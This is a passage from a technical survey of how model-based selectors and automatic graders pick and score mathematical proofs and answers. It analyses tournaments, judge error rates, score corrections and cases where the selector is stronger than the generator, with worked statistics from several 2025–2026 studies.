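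The 95% confidence interval around a score of 47% is about 13 points either way with 60 problems, and about 8 with 134. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that the differences between methods are significant anyway, because every method chose from the same proofs. Sharing the proofs removes one source of noise, but the strength of the evidence still depends on how often the methods disagreed. A lead of 11 points on 60 problems is about seven problems. If the methods differed on only seven problems and the tournament won them all, a result that lopsided would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. If it won ten and lost three, the figure would be 9%. The full tournament's lead over the knockout is only two problems.

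The percentages also put the coverage of the eight proofs between 47% and about 91%. It must be at least 47% because the tournament scored that much by choosing among those proofs. It would be about 91% if o4-mini found every problem equally hard, but the problems vary in difficulty, so the true figure is lower.

Grading mistakes inflate coverage more than they inflate a selector's score. Suppose all eight proofs of a problem are wrong and a grader passes each wrong proof 5% of the time. At least one proof will then pass on about a third of such problems, and a selector that picks a different one will seem to have missed a correct proof. Most disagreements between the graders came from errors in a proof that one of them had overlooked, so they probably passed wrong proofs more often than they failed correct ones. Part of any selection gap measured on this corpus may therefore come from grading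 mistakes.

### Why comparing may work better than scoring

A yes/no verdict can't rank two proofs that both pass, so when a judge passes too many proofs, the choice among them is largely random. In a separate test, o4-mini judged its own proofs correctly 81% of the time. If that rate were the same for correct and incorrect proofs, and all problems were equally hard, a random pick from the accepted proofs would be correct about 60% of the time. Standard selection picked a correct proof only 36% of the time, probably because almost all the proofs that pass on the hardest problems are wrong.

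A judge comparing two proofs of the same statement doesn't need a fixed standard. Even a lenient judge has to prefer one, and it can concentrate on the step where they diverge. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) tested separate and comparative judging on programs rather than proofs, using 500 pairs in which one program was right and the other wrong. When a model judged the programs separately, it approved 96.4% of the right ones but rejected only 62.2% of the wrong ones, and it got both verdicts right in 59.2% of pairs. When it compared the two programs directly, it picked the right one in 86.2% of pairs.

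Those two figures overstate how much comparing the programs helps selection. In about 40% of the pairs, both programs received the same verdict when judged separately. A selector that broke these ties at random would pick the right program about 79% of the time, so comparing the programs gains about 7 points rather than 27.

The evidence from proofs is also more mixed than the Open Proof Corpus suggests. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and human experts scored all 464. The best selector was an o3-based scorer that took the median of five scores for each proof. It beat both a knockout and a full tournament, and its choices averaged 4.14 points out of 7, close to what perfect selection would have achieved. But the scorer had a reference solution and a marking scheme, which would not be available for a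 new problem, and it did significantly worse without them.

### How tournaments produce a ranking, and what they cost

The full tournament turned its results into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each proof has a rating r, and the model assumes that

P(proof i beats proof j) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_j − r_i))

Two proofs with equal ratings each win half the time. A proof rated 1 point higher than its opponent wins 73% of the time, and one rated 2 points higher wins 88%. Fitting means finding the ratings that make the observed results most likely.

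When every proof is compared with every other once, sorting by these ratings gives the same order as counting wins, with a draw counted as half a win. The two orders can differ only when proofs have faced different opponents. For example, if two proofs have each won three matches out of four, the one with the stronger opponents gets the higher rating.

Dekoninck and colleagues call their full tournament "Swiss", but a Swiss tournament in chess skips most of the matches. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for searching mathematical texts, describes the usual schedule. The first round pairs candidates at random, and each later round pairs candidates that have similar numbers of wins and have not yet met. This avoids using model calls to compare clearly unequal candidates. The table shows how many comparisons each format needs if the Swiss tournament has as many rounds as the knockout.

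| Proofs | Knockout | Swiss | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 12 | 28 |
| 16 | 15 | 32 | 120 |
| 256 | 255 | 1,024 | 32,640 |

Judges can favour a proof because of its position in the prompt, and correcting for this bias can double the number of comparisons. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) runs every comparison in both orders and picks a winner at random if the two verdicts conflict.

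The knockout takes few comparisons, but one wrong comparison can eliminate the best proof. Suppose only one of eight proofs is right and it wins each match 80% of the time. It has a 51% chance of surviving all three rounds. With 256 proofs and eight rounds, the chance falls to 17%. In a full tournament of eight, where every proof meets every other, the right proof would win 5.6 of its seven matches on average and could lose one or two and still finish first. But more matches don't help if the judge consistently picks a particular wrong proof over the right one.

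### Models judging their own proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested how accurately four models judged each other's proofs and their own.

| Judge | Accuracy on its own proofs | Average accuracy on the other three models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 80.3% |

Three of the four models, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, were less accurate when judging their own proofs. Each model's accuracy on its own proofs has a margin of error of about five points, so o4-mini's small difference could be chance, but the differences for Gemini and o3 are harder to dismiss. Harder proofs to judge don't fully explain the pattern, because each of the three was the least accurate of the four judges on its own proofs, though only narrowly behind Qwen.

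*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* found a similar pattern with scores. Gemini, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each made its largest errors on proofs from its own model family, even with a marking scheme. Gemini overscored its own proofs by 1.42 points on average. This counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion, made about coding agents, that models judge their own work better because it is familiar.

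A model can overrate its own proofs and still pick the best one. If Gemini added 1.42 points to the score of every proof it wrote, the best proof would still come first. Selection suffers when a model can't detect the errors in its proofs. A model that uses a false lemma when writing a proof will probably accept the lemma again when judging, and then rate a proof that relies on it as highly as a valid one.

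In the selection experiment, o4-mini judged only its own proofs. Gemini might have been the better selector, since its verdicts on o4-mini's proofs were right 87% of the time, compared with 81% for o4-mini's own verdicts. The experiment did not test this, and verdict accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well a model selects proofs.

### Combining tournaments with repeated judgements

In the NVIDIA study *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the conflicting results about tournaments and scoring. They tested both methods with two newer open models on the 60 fully graded problems from the Open Proof Corpus and the 29 problems with o3's proofs. For scoring, they averaged 32 judgments of each proof. The better method depended on the model and the problems, and a single problem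 in the smaller set was worth 3.4 percentage points.

This suggests that the tournaments did better in the original experiment partly because they were compared with a weak form of scoring. But the number of calls can't be the whole explanation, because the knockout used seven calls and still beat verdicts and scores, which used eight. Mahdavi and colleagues also found that adding a reference proof or marking scheme didn't help either method, contrary to the earlier result with o3.

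They then combined the two methods, using a knockout to reduce a large pool to a short list and having the model judge each proof on the list many times. With 256 proofs, a short list of 16 and 32 judgements per listed proof, this takes 240 comparisons and 512 judgements, compared with 8,192 judgements if the model judged all 256 proofs 32 times. On problems with final answers, the combination matched or beat the knockout alone and was far better than majority voting.

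There is little evidence for proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues tried the combination on one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, chosen because GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, could barely solve it. The combination selected a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without the extra computation never did. The researchers call the result preliminary.

On the 60 problems from the Open Proof Corpus, averaging the scores of a panel of different models generally did not beat the best single model. A weaker judge's scores dilute a stronger one's, and judges that miss the same errors add little to each other. The one exception was a panel that included a small model trained on other proofs from the corpus. That model may simply have learned what the corpus's graders tended to accept.

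### The 2026 olympiad and the gap that remains

A year later, NVIDIA entered a system in the IMO that used a mixed panel in a different way. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which used three versions of the model Nemotron 3 Ultra. It first wrote 384 proofs for each problem. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were favourable. If none passed, the system revised the most promising proofs and tried again. At the end, all three versions scored up to three finalists 16 times each, and the proof with the highest average went to the official graders.

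A panel that requires unanimity gives every judge a veto, which averaging their scores does not. Moshkov and colleagues measured the effect on 300 proofs, using three models from other companies as the standard of correctness. The stricter of the two versions accepted eight wrong proofs when it judged alone, and the other version vetoed six of them. But the panel also rejected 81% of the correct proofs. A system that keeps searching can tolerate this, because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search. Adding the third version to the panel removed only two more proofs, both correct. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) also found that panels accepted fewer wrong proofs, but fewer correct ones too, when they required a unanimous vote instead of a majority.

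Variety helped more in writing proofs than in scoring them. In a test on 30 problems with a fixed judge, doubling one version's attempts from 128 to 256 added 4 points out of a possible 210. Using about the same computation for 64 attempts by a second version added 24 points.

The system scored 30 points out of 42 at IMO 2026, one above the gold threshold. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. This is a selected score in the strict sense, because human graders marked one proof per problem and had no part in choosing it. On the two failed problems, the system's own judges and the three outside models all gave too much credit. They partly failed to recognize flawed proofs, but a perfect selector would have raised the score only if the pool held better ones. The search for one of those problems continued for hours after the contest and produced a proof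 that independent mathematicians gave four points out of seven.

These 30 points (71%) are hard to compare with results from the year before, partly because the problems change every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested general models on the 2025 olympiad, and the best scored slightly under 40%. Each model gave four answers to every problem, two people graded each proof, and the score was the average of the four. This average measures single-attempt accuracy if each answer came from one attempt, and selected accuracy if a selector picked each answer from a larger pool. It doesn't measure coverage, which would give credit for the best of the four.

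Neither contest result shows what share of the possible gain the selector captured, because that would require people to grade the whole pool. Human graders aren't needed when answers can be checked automatically. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two small open models choose among 128 of their own answers to each mathematics, programming or puzzle problem. Their selector shuffles the answers into random groups of four, has the model score the answers in each group together, and repeats this with new groups. It beat the best earlier method by 2 to 7 points on mathematics and puzzles, but across all six combinations of model and task it averaged 14.3 points below coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the pool.

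Buvanesh and colleagues explain why more judging doesn't close this gap. Take a right answer and a wrong one, and let p be the probability that the selector ranks the wrong one higher. They split this error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias, which reflects consistent mistakes, and the second is the variance, which reflects inconsistency between runs. If a single judgement gets the order wrong 30% of the time, averaging many judgements pushes p towards 0 and both parts vanish. If it gets the order wrong 70% of the time, averaging pushes p towards 1, so the variance still vanishes but the selector picks the wrong answer every time.

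In the experiments, variance kept falling as the models made more judgements, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Scoring answers in groups produced less bias than scoring them one at a time, although on programming problems groups of eight were worse than groups of four. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate from the trend to estimate that, with enough judging, bias would make up 91–99% of the remaining ranking error.

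## Scores awarded by automatic proof graders

Human examiners marked NVIDIA's proofs at the 2026 olympiad. A developer comparing dozens of versions of a model can't arrange human marking for each one, so another model often grades the proofs. Its errors then affect the published score. Passing a wrong proof raises that score, whereas a mistake by the model that selects answers lowers it.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic grader that Google DeepMind built for IMO-Bench, its set of olympiad-level tests released in November 2025. The proof-writing part, IMO-ProofBench, has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. Olympiad medallists wrote 18 of the advanced problems for the benchmark, so no model could have seen them before. A human expert scores each proof from 0 to 7 points.

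The automatic grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a detailed prompt. It takes the problem, the proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines, then puts the proof into one of four classes: correct (7 points), almost correct (6), partial (1) or incorrect (0). DeepMind still used human experts to grade the paper's main proof results.

Grading short answers is much easier than grading proofs. DeepMind's short-answer grader only has to match an answer such as "all real numbers except −4" to an answer key written in symbols, and it agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 answers.

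### How a high correlation can hide wrong marks

Luong and colleagues tested the proof grader on 840 proofs that 14 models had written and experts had already marked. For each model, they averaged the grader's marks and the experts' marks. The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, where 1 would mean an exact straight-line relationship, with both averages rising together. Across 170 internal DeepMind systems, the correlation was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

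These figures describe averages over 30 proofs, in which random errors largely cancel. Suppose the grader's mark for a single proof typically differs from the expert's by 2.5 points out of 7, at random. Averaging 30 proofs reduces the typical error to about 0.46 points, or 6.5% of full marks. The models' expert scores on the advanced problems have a standard deviation of about 16.5 percentage points, so the real differences between models would be much larger than the errors. The correlation would be 0.93, the same as the published figure, even though the marks for single proofs would be close to useless.

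The correlation also depends heavily on DeepMind's own Gemini Deep Think. It scored 65.7% on the advanced problems, while most of the other models scored below 25%, and it accounts for about three-fifths of the variance in the expert scores. Without it, the same random errors would give a correlation of about 0.84.

Correlation also doesn't detect errors that change all scores by the same linear formula. A grader that passed 80% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones would, on average, give 35% to a model whose true score is 10%, and 60% to a model whose true score is 60%. The reported scores would rise in a straight line with the true scores, so the correlation would be perfect and the ranking correct, but the weaker model's reported score would be 3.5 times its true score.

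DeepMind released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with human marks, to test graders on single proofs. The grader sees only the problem and the proof, and sorts the proof into one of four classes. The classes are about equally common, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. OpenAI's o3 did best, classifying 54.0% of the proofs correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind DeepMind's own grader, classified 44.3% correctly, and its marks differed from the expert's by an average of 2.1 points out of 7.

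Luong and colleagues point out that part of the difference comes from the missing reference solution and guidelines. The four-class measure is also harsh, because confusing 0 points with 1 counts as much as confusing 0 with 7. Even with the extra material, the automatic grader sometimes missed large logical errors or penalized correct proofs that took an unusual route. Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human checks when the mark for an individual proof matters.

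### Right or wrong on a single proof

Judging a proof simply right or wrong is easier, and models do much better at it. Dekoninck and colleagues tested judges on 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, of which 36% were right. Mahdavi and colleagues later added to the comparison two methods that can't follow a mathematical argument.

| Judge | Accuracy, one verdict | Accuracy, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
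| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Small text classifier | 75.3% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| Rule based on two text patterns | 65.1% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models judge proofs as well as people do, because GPT-5 matches the human labels on 90.8% of proofs and two human graders match each other on 90.4%. If each grader errs about 5% of the time, even a perfect judge would match the labels on only about 95% of proofs. GPT-5's 90.8% would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 95%, the same as a human grader's.

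The calculation assumes that GPT-5 and the human graders make unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes may be related, because the humans did much of their grading with guidance from o4-mini's lists of possible errors. However, Dekoninck and colleagues found that the lists did not significantly change how often the human graders' verdicts agreed with o4-mini's.

The rule in the table marks a proof wrong if the problem contains the word "triangle". It marks any other proof right if the text contains three hyphens in a row, and wrong if not. This works because the models usually got geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, used hyphens to separate sections. The rule's 65% is only slightly better than the roughly 64% it would score by marking every proof wrong, since 36% of the proofs in the set are right.

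The text classifier's result is more worrying. Mahdavi and colleagues used a small language model to convert each problem and proof into a list of numbers, then trained a simple network on these lists. The network beat always giving the same answer by about 11 points, or some 33 proofs, using only clues such as topic and style. GPT-5 did much better, so it must use more than these clues, but the test can't show how much of any judge's accuracy comes from similar ones. Such clues wouldn't help a judge grade a system that had learned to write wrong proofs in the style of right ones.

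The wording of a judge's prompt affects its accuracy too. Mahdavi and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-30B three prompts and had it judge 204 proofs from recent contests. With a general-purpose prompt, it accepted almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With the Open Proof Corpus prompt, 23% of accepted proofs were correct. With a stricter prompt from a Gemini-based olympiad solver, 58% were, and the judge still accepted 87% of the correct proofs. A benchmark graded with the general-purpose prompt would have counted about 5.5 times as many correct proofs as there were, and one graded with the strict prompt about 1.5 times as many.

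Training the judge on human verdicts removed most of the difference between the prompts, but it hardly changed the judge's precision on problems with a known final answer, where a confident style doesn't help. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to detect surface signs of a weak proof, such as missing justifications, more than mathematical errors.

GPT-5 also graded 48 proofs for two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USA olympiad. A weaker open model had written the proofs, and all of them contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. It was right on 85% of the proofs, yet it would have reported a score of 15% for a system whose true score was zero. Giving it a correct solution for comparison did not solve the problem, and neither did taking the majority of five verdicts.

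### Several cheap judges

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, a study from August 2026, tested three inexpensive open models as graders on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. Each grader saw a reference solution. A proof passed if its mark was 6 or 7, and 34.1% of the proofs passed according to the human marks. The table gives the score each grader would have reported, calculated from its published precision and recall.

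| Grader | Agreement with experts | Right proofs passed (TPR) | Wrong proofs passed (FPR) | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 81% | 10% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 89% | 18% | 42% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 95% | 28% | 51% |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 91% | 16% | 42% |
| All three must pass it | 87.9% | 78% | 7% | 31% |

The majority and the unanimous panel agree with the experts almost equally often, yet they give the same proofs scores of 42% and 31%. DeepSeek's score of 34% is almost exactly right because its false passes and false failures happen to cancel. They wouldn't cancel on a set with a different share of correct proofs.

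Before grading the last 600 proofs, the study predicted that the unanimous rule would agree with the experts most often. It did not, and the combined rules' agreement rates were within about a point of each other. The trade-off between false passes and false failures held up on those proofs and on a separate set. The study recommends the unanimous rule where a false pass would be harmful.

Of the 45 wrong proofs that all three judges passed, 32 were mostly right, with a human mark of 4 or 5. The judges could only award 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to choose between 1 and 6 for such proofs.

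### How well current models find errors

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well models find errors in economics papers that estimate the effects of taxes, laws and other policies. Its benchmark, CRED, is based on a written classification of research errors. Recall, the share of errors in the test papers that a model detects, was about 30% for the first reasoning models, some eighteen months before the paper. The best models reached about 83% by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July 2026.

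This recall is the share of errors found, so it differs from the TPR in the table above, which is the share of correct proofs passed. A model that flagged every sentence in a paper would have a recall of 100%, so interpreting recall also requires precision, the share of reported errors that are real. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision only on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure for the model with 99% recall.

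A grader with high recall passes few wrong proofs, but if its precision is low, it also fails many right ones. The CRED result is therefore good evidence that current models can have a far lower false-positive rate than GPT-5 had on those 48 proofs, at least for the kinds of error in the classification. It doesn't show how many sound papers the same model would reject. It also concerns economics, where an error may be a mismatch between a claim and its data rather than a gap in a proof.

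The 99% comes from papers with one error each, and recall fell when a paper had several. That matters less for a pass or fail grade than for a full report of the errors, since one detected error is enough to fail the paper. A checker that independently caught each of two errors 80% of the time would miss both in 4% of papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person should check.

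### Correcting a score for known errors

If one knows how often a grader errs, one can correct the score it reports. Let s be the true share of right proofs and q the share that the grader passes. It passes right proofs at the true-positive rate and wrong ones at the false-positive rate, so

q = s·TPR + (1 − s)·FPR

Solving for the true score gives

s = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a system's true score is 20%, and the grader has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10. Out of 100 proofs, the grader passes 19 of the 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 incorrect ones, so the measured score is 27%. The formula recovers the true score: (0.27 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 20%.

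The correction needs good estimates of the error rates, especially the FPR when most proofs are wrong. If the 10% FPR came from a trial in which the grader passed 5 of 50 wrong proofs, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. The corrected score could then be anywhere from 25% (if the FPR is 4%) to 8% (if it is 21%).

The error rates must also come from proofs like the ones being graded. The cheap-judge study ran the same three models, with the same prompt, on 435 other proofs that experts had marked. Gemma's false positive rate was 28% on the first set and 8% on the second. Its uncorrected score on the second set was 24.8%, fairly close to the true figure of 21.6%. Correcting that score with the error rates from the first set gives −4%.

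### Why selection breaks the correction

A selector changes which proofs reach the grader. Suppose the system now writes many proofs for each problem and submits the one its selector ranks highest. To isolate the effect on the grader, suppose also that the true score stays at 20%, but the wrong proofs the selector picks are more likely to pass the grader, so the FPR rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Of every 100 submitted proofs, the grader now passes 19 right ones and 24 wrong ones, for a reported score of 43%. Someone who applies the old correction gets (0.43 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 39%, nearly double the true score.

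An FPR can easily rise that much. Suppose all eight of a system's proofs for a problem are wrong, and the grader independently has a 10% chance of passing each one. The chance that it passes at least one is 57%. If the selector is the same model and reaches the same verdicts, it will submit a proof that the grader passes whenever there is one, so the FPR on such problems becomes 57%. If the selector's mistakes are unrelated to the grader's, the FPR stays at 10%. When the two share mistakes, over-optimisation, in which more search finds more of a selector's blind spots, also raises the reported score.

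The grader is independent of the selector if it passes wrong proofs at the same rate whether or not the selector picked them. Using one model for both jobs is the clearest violation. Two models can also share errors because one was trained on the other's output, and even models from different companies often accept the same wrong answers. A reference solution helps in principle because it gives the grader information the selector lacks, but GPT-5 still passed wrong proofs when it had one.

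A selector makes the grader's job harder even when its errors are unrelated to the grader's. It removes the crude failures and leaves polished proofs with one subtle gap, much like the near misses that all three cheap judges passed. Error rates measured on ordinary proofs will usually understate how often the grader errs on these. Evaluators should therefore calibrate the grader on proofs the selector has chosen, and recalibrate it when the selector or the number of attempts changes.

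For this, people need to regrade only a random sample of the proofs that the grader passed and another of those it failed. In the example, 19 of every 43 passed proofs are right (44%), as is 1 of every 57 failed ones (2%). The true score is the weighted sum, 0.43 × 44% + 0.57 × 2%, or 20%. With 50 passed proofs in the sample, chance would move the result by up to about six points either way, much less than the 19-point error from the old correction.

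### Nemotron-Cascade 2

Yang and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, a 2026 model, scored 72.9% on IMO-ProofBench and 53.4% on its advanced half. An open model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, graded each proof 64 times using DeepMind's prompt.

Yang and colleagues checked the grader against human experts, who had given another system, DeepSeek-Math-V2, 61.9% on the advanced problems. Averaging the grader's 64 marks for each proof gave the same system 73.8%, nearly 12 points higher. The researchers therefore adopted a stricter rule, under which a proof gets zero if any of its 64 marks is zero, and the average otherwise. This lowered the score to 57.7%, about four points below the experts'.

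The rule is very strict for some proofs. A correct proof that the grader would fail only 1% of the time has just a 53% chance of getting 64 marks without a zero. The total may be close to the experts' total because the rule fails some proofs too harshly and passes others too generously. Those errors would cancel only for a system with a similar score and similar proofs. Yang and colleagues chose the rule using one system and 30 problems, so its success on that system isn't an independent test.

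A larger concern is that the grader, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, also generated the data from which Nemotron-Cascade 2 learned to write and check proofs, including about 400,000 examples of checking. On the harder problems, Nemotron-Cascade 2 writes 128 proofs, judges each of them 64 times, and revises the 32 it rates highest, for up to eight rounds. So a model that learned to judge proofs from the grader also selects the proofs that the grader scores. Its advanced score rose from 40.7% after the first round to 53.4% after the fifth. Some of that rise probably reflects better proofs, but the score would also rise if the two models made the same errors in judging them, and the check on DeepSeek-Math-V2 can't separate these explanations. Having experts mark the first-round and fifth-round proofs would show how much the proofs improved.

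People were more involved in the model's result at the 2025 olympiad, where it scored 35 out of 42. A former gold medallist, who is one of the paper's authors, marked every solution except the one to Problem 2, and NVIDIA published the solutions with the comments. The model had solved Problem 2 with long coordinate calculations that a person would struggle to check, so a model grader awarded the seven points using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The gold threshold that year was 35, so the medal depends on that mark.

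Releases that use different graders are also hard to compare. QED-Nano, a much smaller model, scored 54.0% on the same 60 problems under another judge, and Yang and colleagues say the two scores aren't directly comparable. Luong and colleagues avoid this problem on their leaderboard by having experts grade the proofs.

### The case for automatic grading

Automatic grading makes it possible to run experiments that would cost too much to grade by hand. In the cheap-judge study, GPT-OSS-120B cost $0.0016 per proof and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.16, though they agreed with the experts about equally often on a sample of 200. People took about 90 hours to grade 864 proofs for *ProofVerifier*, and grading the same proofs with GPT-OSS-120B would cost about $1.40.

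A model grader can also apply one prompt and one marking scheme to every system, whereas human graders change from one study to the next. But its grades can vary between runs. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the experts ranged from 83% to 87.5% over four runs on the same 200 proofs, perhaps partly because different companies' servers handled the requests. The unanimous panel's agreement varied less, from 89.5% to 91.5%.

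Human graders make mistakes too, and some disagreements between a model and an expert have no clear answer. In the cheap-judge study, GPT-5.5 regraded 40 proofs on which the unanimous panel and the human grader disagreed. It saw neither verdict, and it agreed with the human on 22 proofs and with the panel on 18. Many of these cases depended on convention, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. GPT-5.5 is also a model and may share the panel's errors, so the result shows only that the human marks can be disputed.

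These arguments are strongest when a developer uses the same selector to compare versions of one model, because an error that affects every version equally doesn't change their ranking. They are weakest for a published score from a system that searched through hundreds of proofs, since such a search has the most chances to turn up a persuasive error. Persuasive proofs may also fool people more often, but a person who took no part in training the selector is less likely to make the same mistakes. At the pace of the *ProofVerifier* graders, regrading 50 passed and 50 failed proofs would take about ten hours.

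## When the selector is stronger than the generator

In most of the systems described so far, a model chose among its own answers or those of a similarly capable model. A much stronger selector can work out the answer itself and submit whichever candidate matches. The score then mostly reflects the stronger model's ability to solve the problem, even though the weaker model wrote the submitted answer.

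*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this with questions about long videos. The generator, Qwen3.5-27B, received 64 frames spread evenly through each video and answered each question eight times. The selector received its own sample of frames and the eight candidate answers, then picked one. The main benchmark, Video-Holmes, has 1,837 six-option questions about 270 videos.

A single answer from Qwen was right 55.6% of the time, and a majority vote over eight answers was right 58.9% of the time. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol selected the answer, the score was 62.0%. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate, was 78.8%, which leaves a selection gap of about 17 points. Doubling the number of candidates to 16 raised coverage to 82.5% but raised the majority vote's score only to 59.0%.

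*Selecting or Solving?* treats the 20-point gap between the vote and coverage as right answers that a better selector could recover. This is probably an overestimate for multiple-choice questions, because repeated guessing often produces the right answer. Eight random guesses among six options include it 77% of the time, and sixteen include it 95% of the time. Some of Qwen's right answers were presumably lucky too, with no sound reasoning for a selector to recognise.

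### The selection increment

The selection increment is a selector's accuracy when it picks among candidate answers, minus its accuracy when it answers the same questions without seeing the candidates. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62% when picking and 54.1% on its own, so its increment is 7.9 points. Its own score is slightly below Qwen's, perhaps partly because it saw only 32 frames per video. Neither model came close to 62% with a single answer of its own, so the 62% is a result of the two models together.

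The table compares five selectors on the same candidates. Phi-3.5-Vision is a small Microsoft model, and Muse Spark 1.1 comes from Meta, which funded the study.

| Selector | Answering alone | Selecting | Increment (points) | Lead over the vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | 19.3 | −7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | 17.6 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | 10.9 | −0.3 |
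| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Phi has the largest increment but is the worst selector. Its choices were right less often than the vote, and less often than random picks, which would be right 55.6% of the time. Picking at random would have given Phi an increment of 23 points, and copying the vote would have given it 26.

The increment shrinks as selectors get stronger mainly because it is the selecting score minus the score for answering alone, and stronger models have more to subtract. Selecting scores vary less because every selector starts from the same candidates. More than half of these are right, so even a poor selector scores above 50%. The selecting scores in the table span only 10 points, while the scores for answering alone span 27. The increment depends on the score for answering alone rather than on model size. On EgoSchema,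 another video benchmark, InternVL3-38B scored 72.4% alone and InternVL3-8B scored 79.2%. The larger model had the larger increment, 5.6 points against 0.4, although its selections were slightly less accurate.

Anything that makes a selector's direct answers worse also inflates the increment. When Qwen selected among its own answers, the first measurement gave an increment of 28.7 points because Qwen scored only 27.7% when answering directly, although it had averaged 55.6% as the generator. A limit of 1,024 tokens had cut its direct answers short and affected its selections much less. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its selections were right 58.95% of the time, the same as the vote's accuracy.

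Phi does poorly partly because it favors options near the top of the list. On EgoSchema, the first of the five options was right 20% of the time, but Phi chose it 28% of the time. The last option was right 23% of the time, but Phi chose it only 13% of the time. Showing Phi 64 frames instead of 24 lowered its score on Video-Holmes to 49.3%.

Agrawal and colleagues worked out how good a selector must be before it should overrule a vote. In their GSM8K experiment, an answer with one vote out of four was right 9.7% of the time and an answer with three votes 77.8% of the time, so the odds of being right were about 32 times higher for the three-vote answer. The selector must therefore be more than about 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one (its TPR/FPR ratio) before its approval alone justifies choosing the single-vote answer. When the small models checked their own answers,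 the ratio was 1.6, and they scored 3.3 points below the vote. With the same prompt and candidates, OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 47.5 and scored 5.0 points above the vote.

### Comparing a selector with the vote and with itself

A selector should outperform both a vote over the same candidates and the answers it gives when it tackles the questions directly. Muse's results on three other video benchmarks show why both comparisons are needed.

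| Benchmark | Vote over Qwen's answers | Muse alone | Muse selecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 79.2% | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| MLVU-Test | 73.2% | 68.3% | 74.0% |
| VRBench | 91.0% | 84.1% | 87.8% |

On TempCompass, Muse's selections beat the vote by eight points, but Muse did slightly better without the candidates, so a user would do better to skip Qwen and ask Muse directly. On VRBench, the candidates helped Muse, but the vote was more accurate and needed no second model. Selection beat both alternatives only on MLVU-Test, where its lead over the vote was within the noise.

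A selector can also submit an answer that no candidate gave. Muse did this on 4.7% of TempCompass questions, and most of those answers were right. Counting them as wrong lowers its score from 87.2% to 83.3%. On Video-Holmes, the same rule cuts GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the vote from 3.1 to 1.8 points. *Selecting or Solving?* treats the 1.8-point lead as not established, because it isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

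Both comparisons should use equal compute. The pipeline generates eight answers with Qwen and runs a second model on the video, and the same compute could produce more votes or more direct answers from the stronger model. More votes would hardly help on Video-Holmes, since eight extra candidates moved the vote by 0.1 points. It is harder to rule out that more direct answers would help. The study did not match the methods by tokens, but a vote over eight of Muse's own answers scored 59.5%, compared with 61.9% when Muse chose among Qwen's. The comparison isn't exact, because Muse was given 32 frames for the vote and 48 when selecting, but it suggests that choosing among Qwen's candidates improved accuracy in a way that sampling Muse repeatedly did not.

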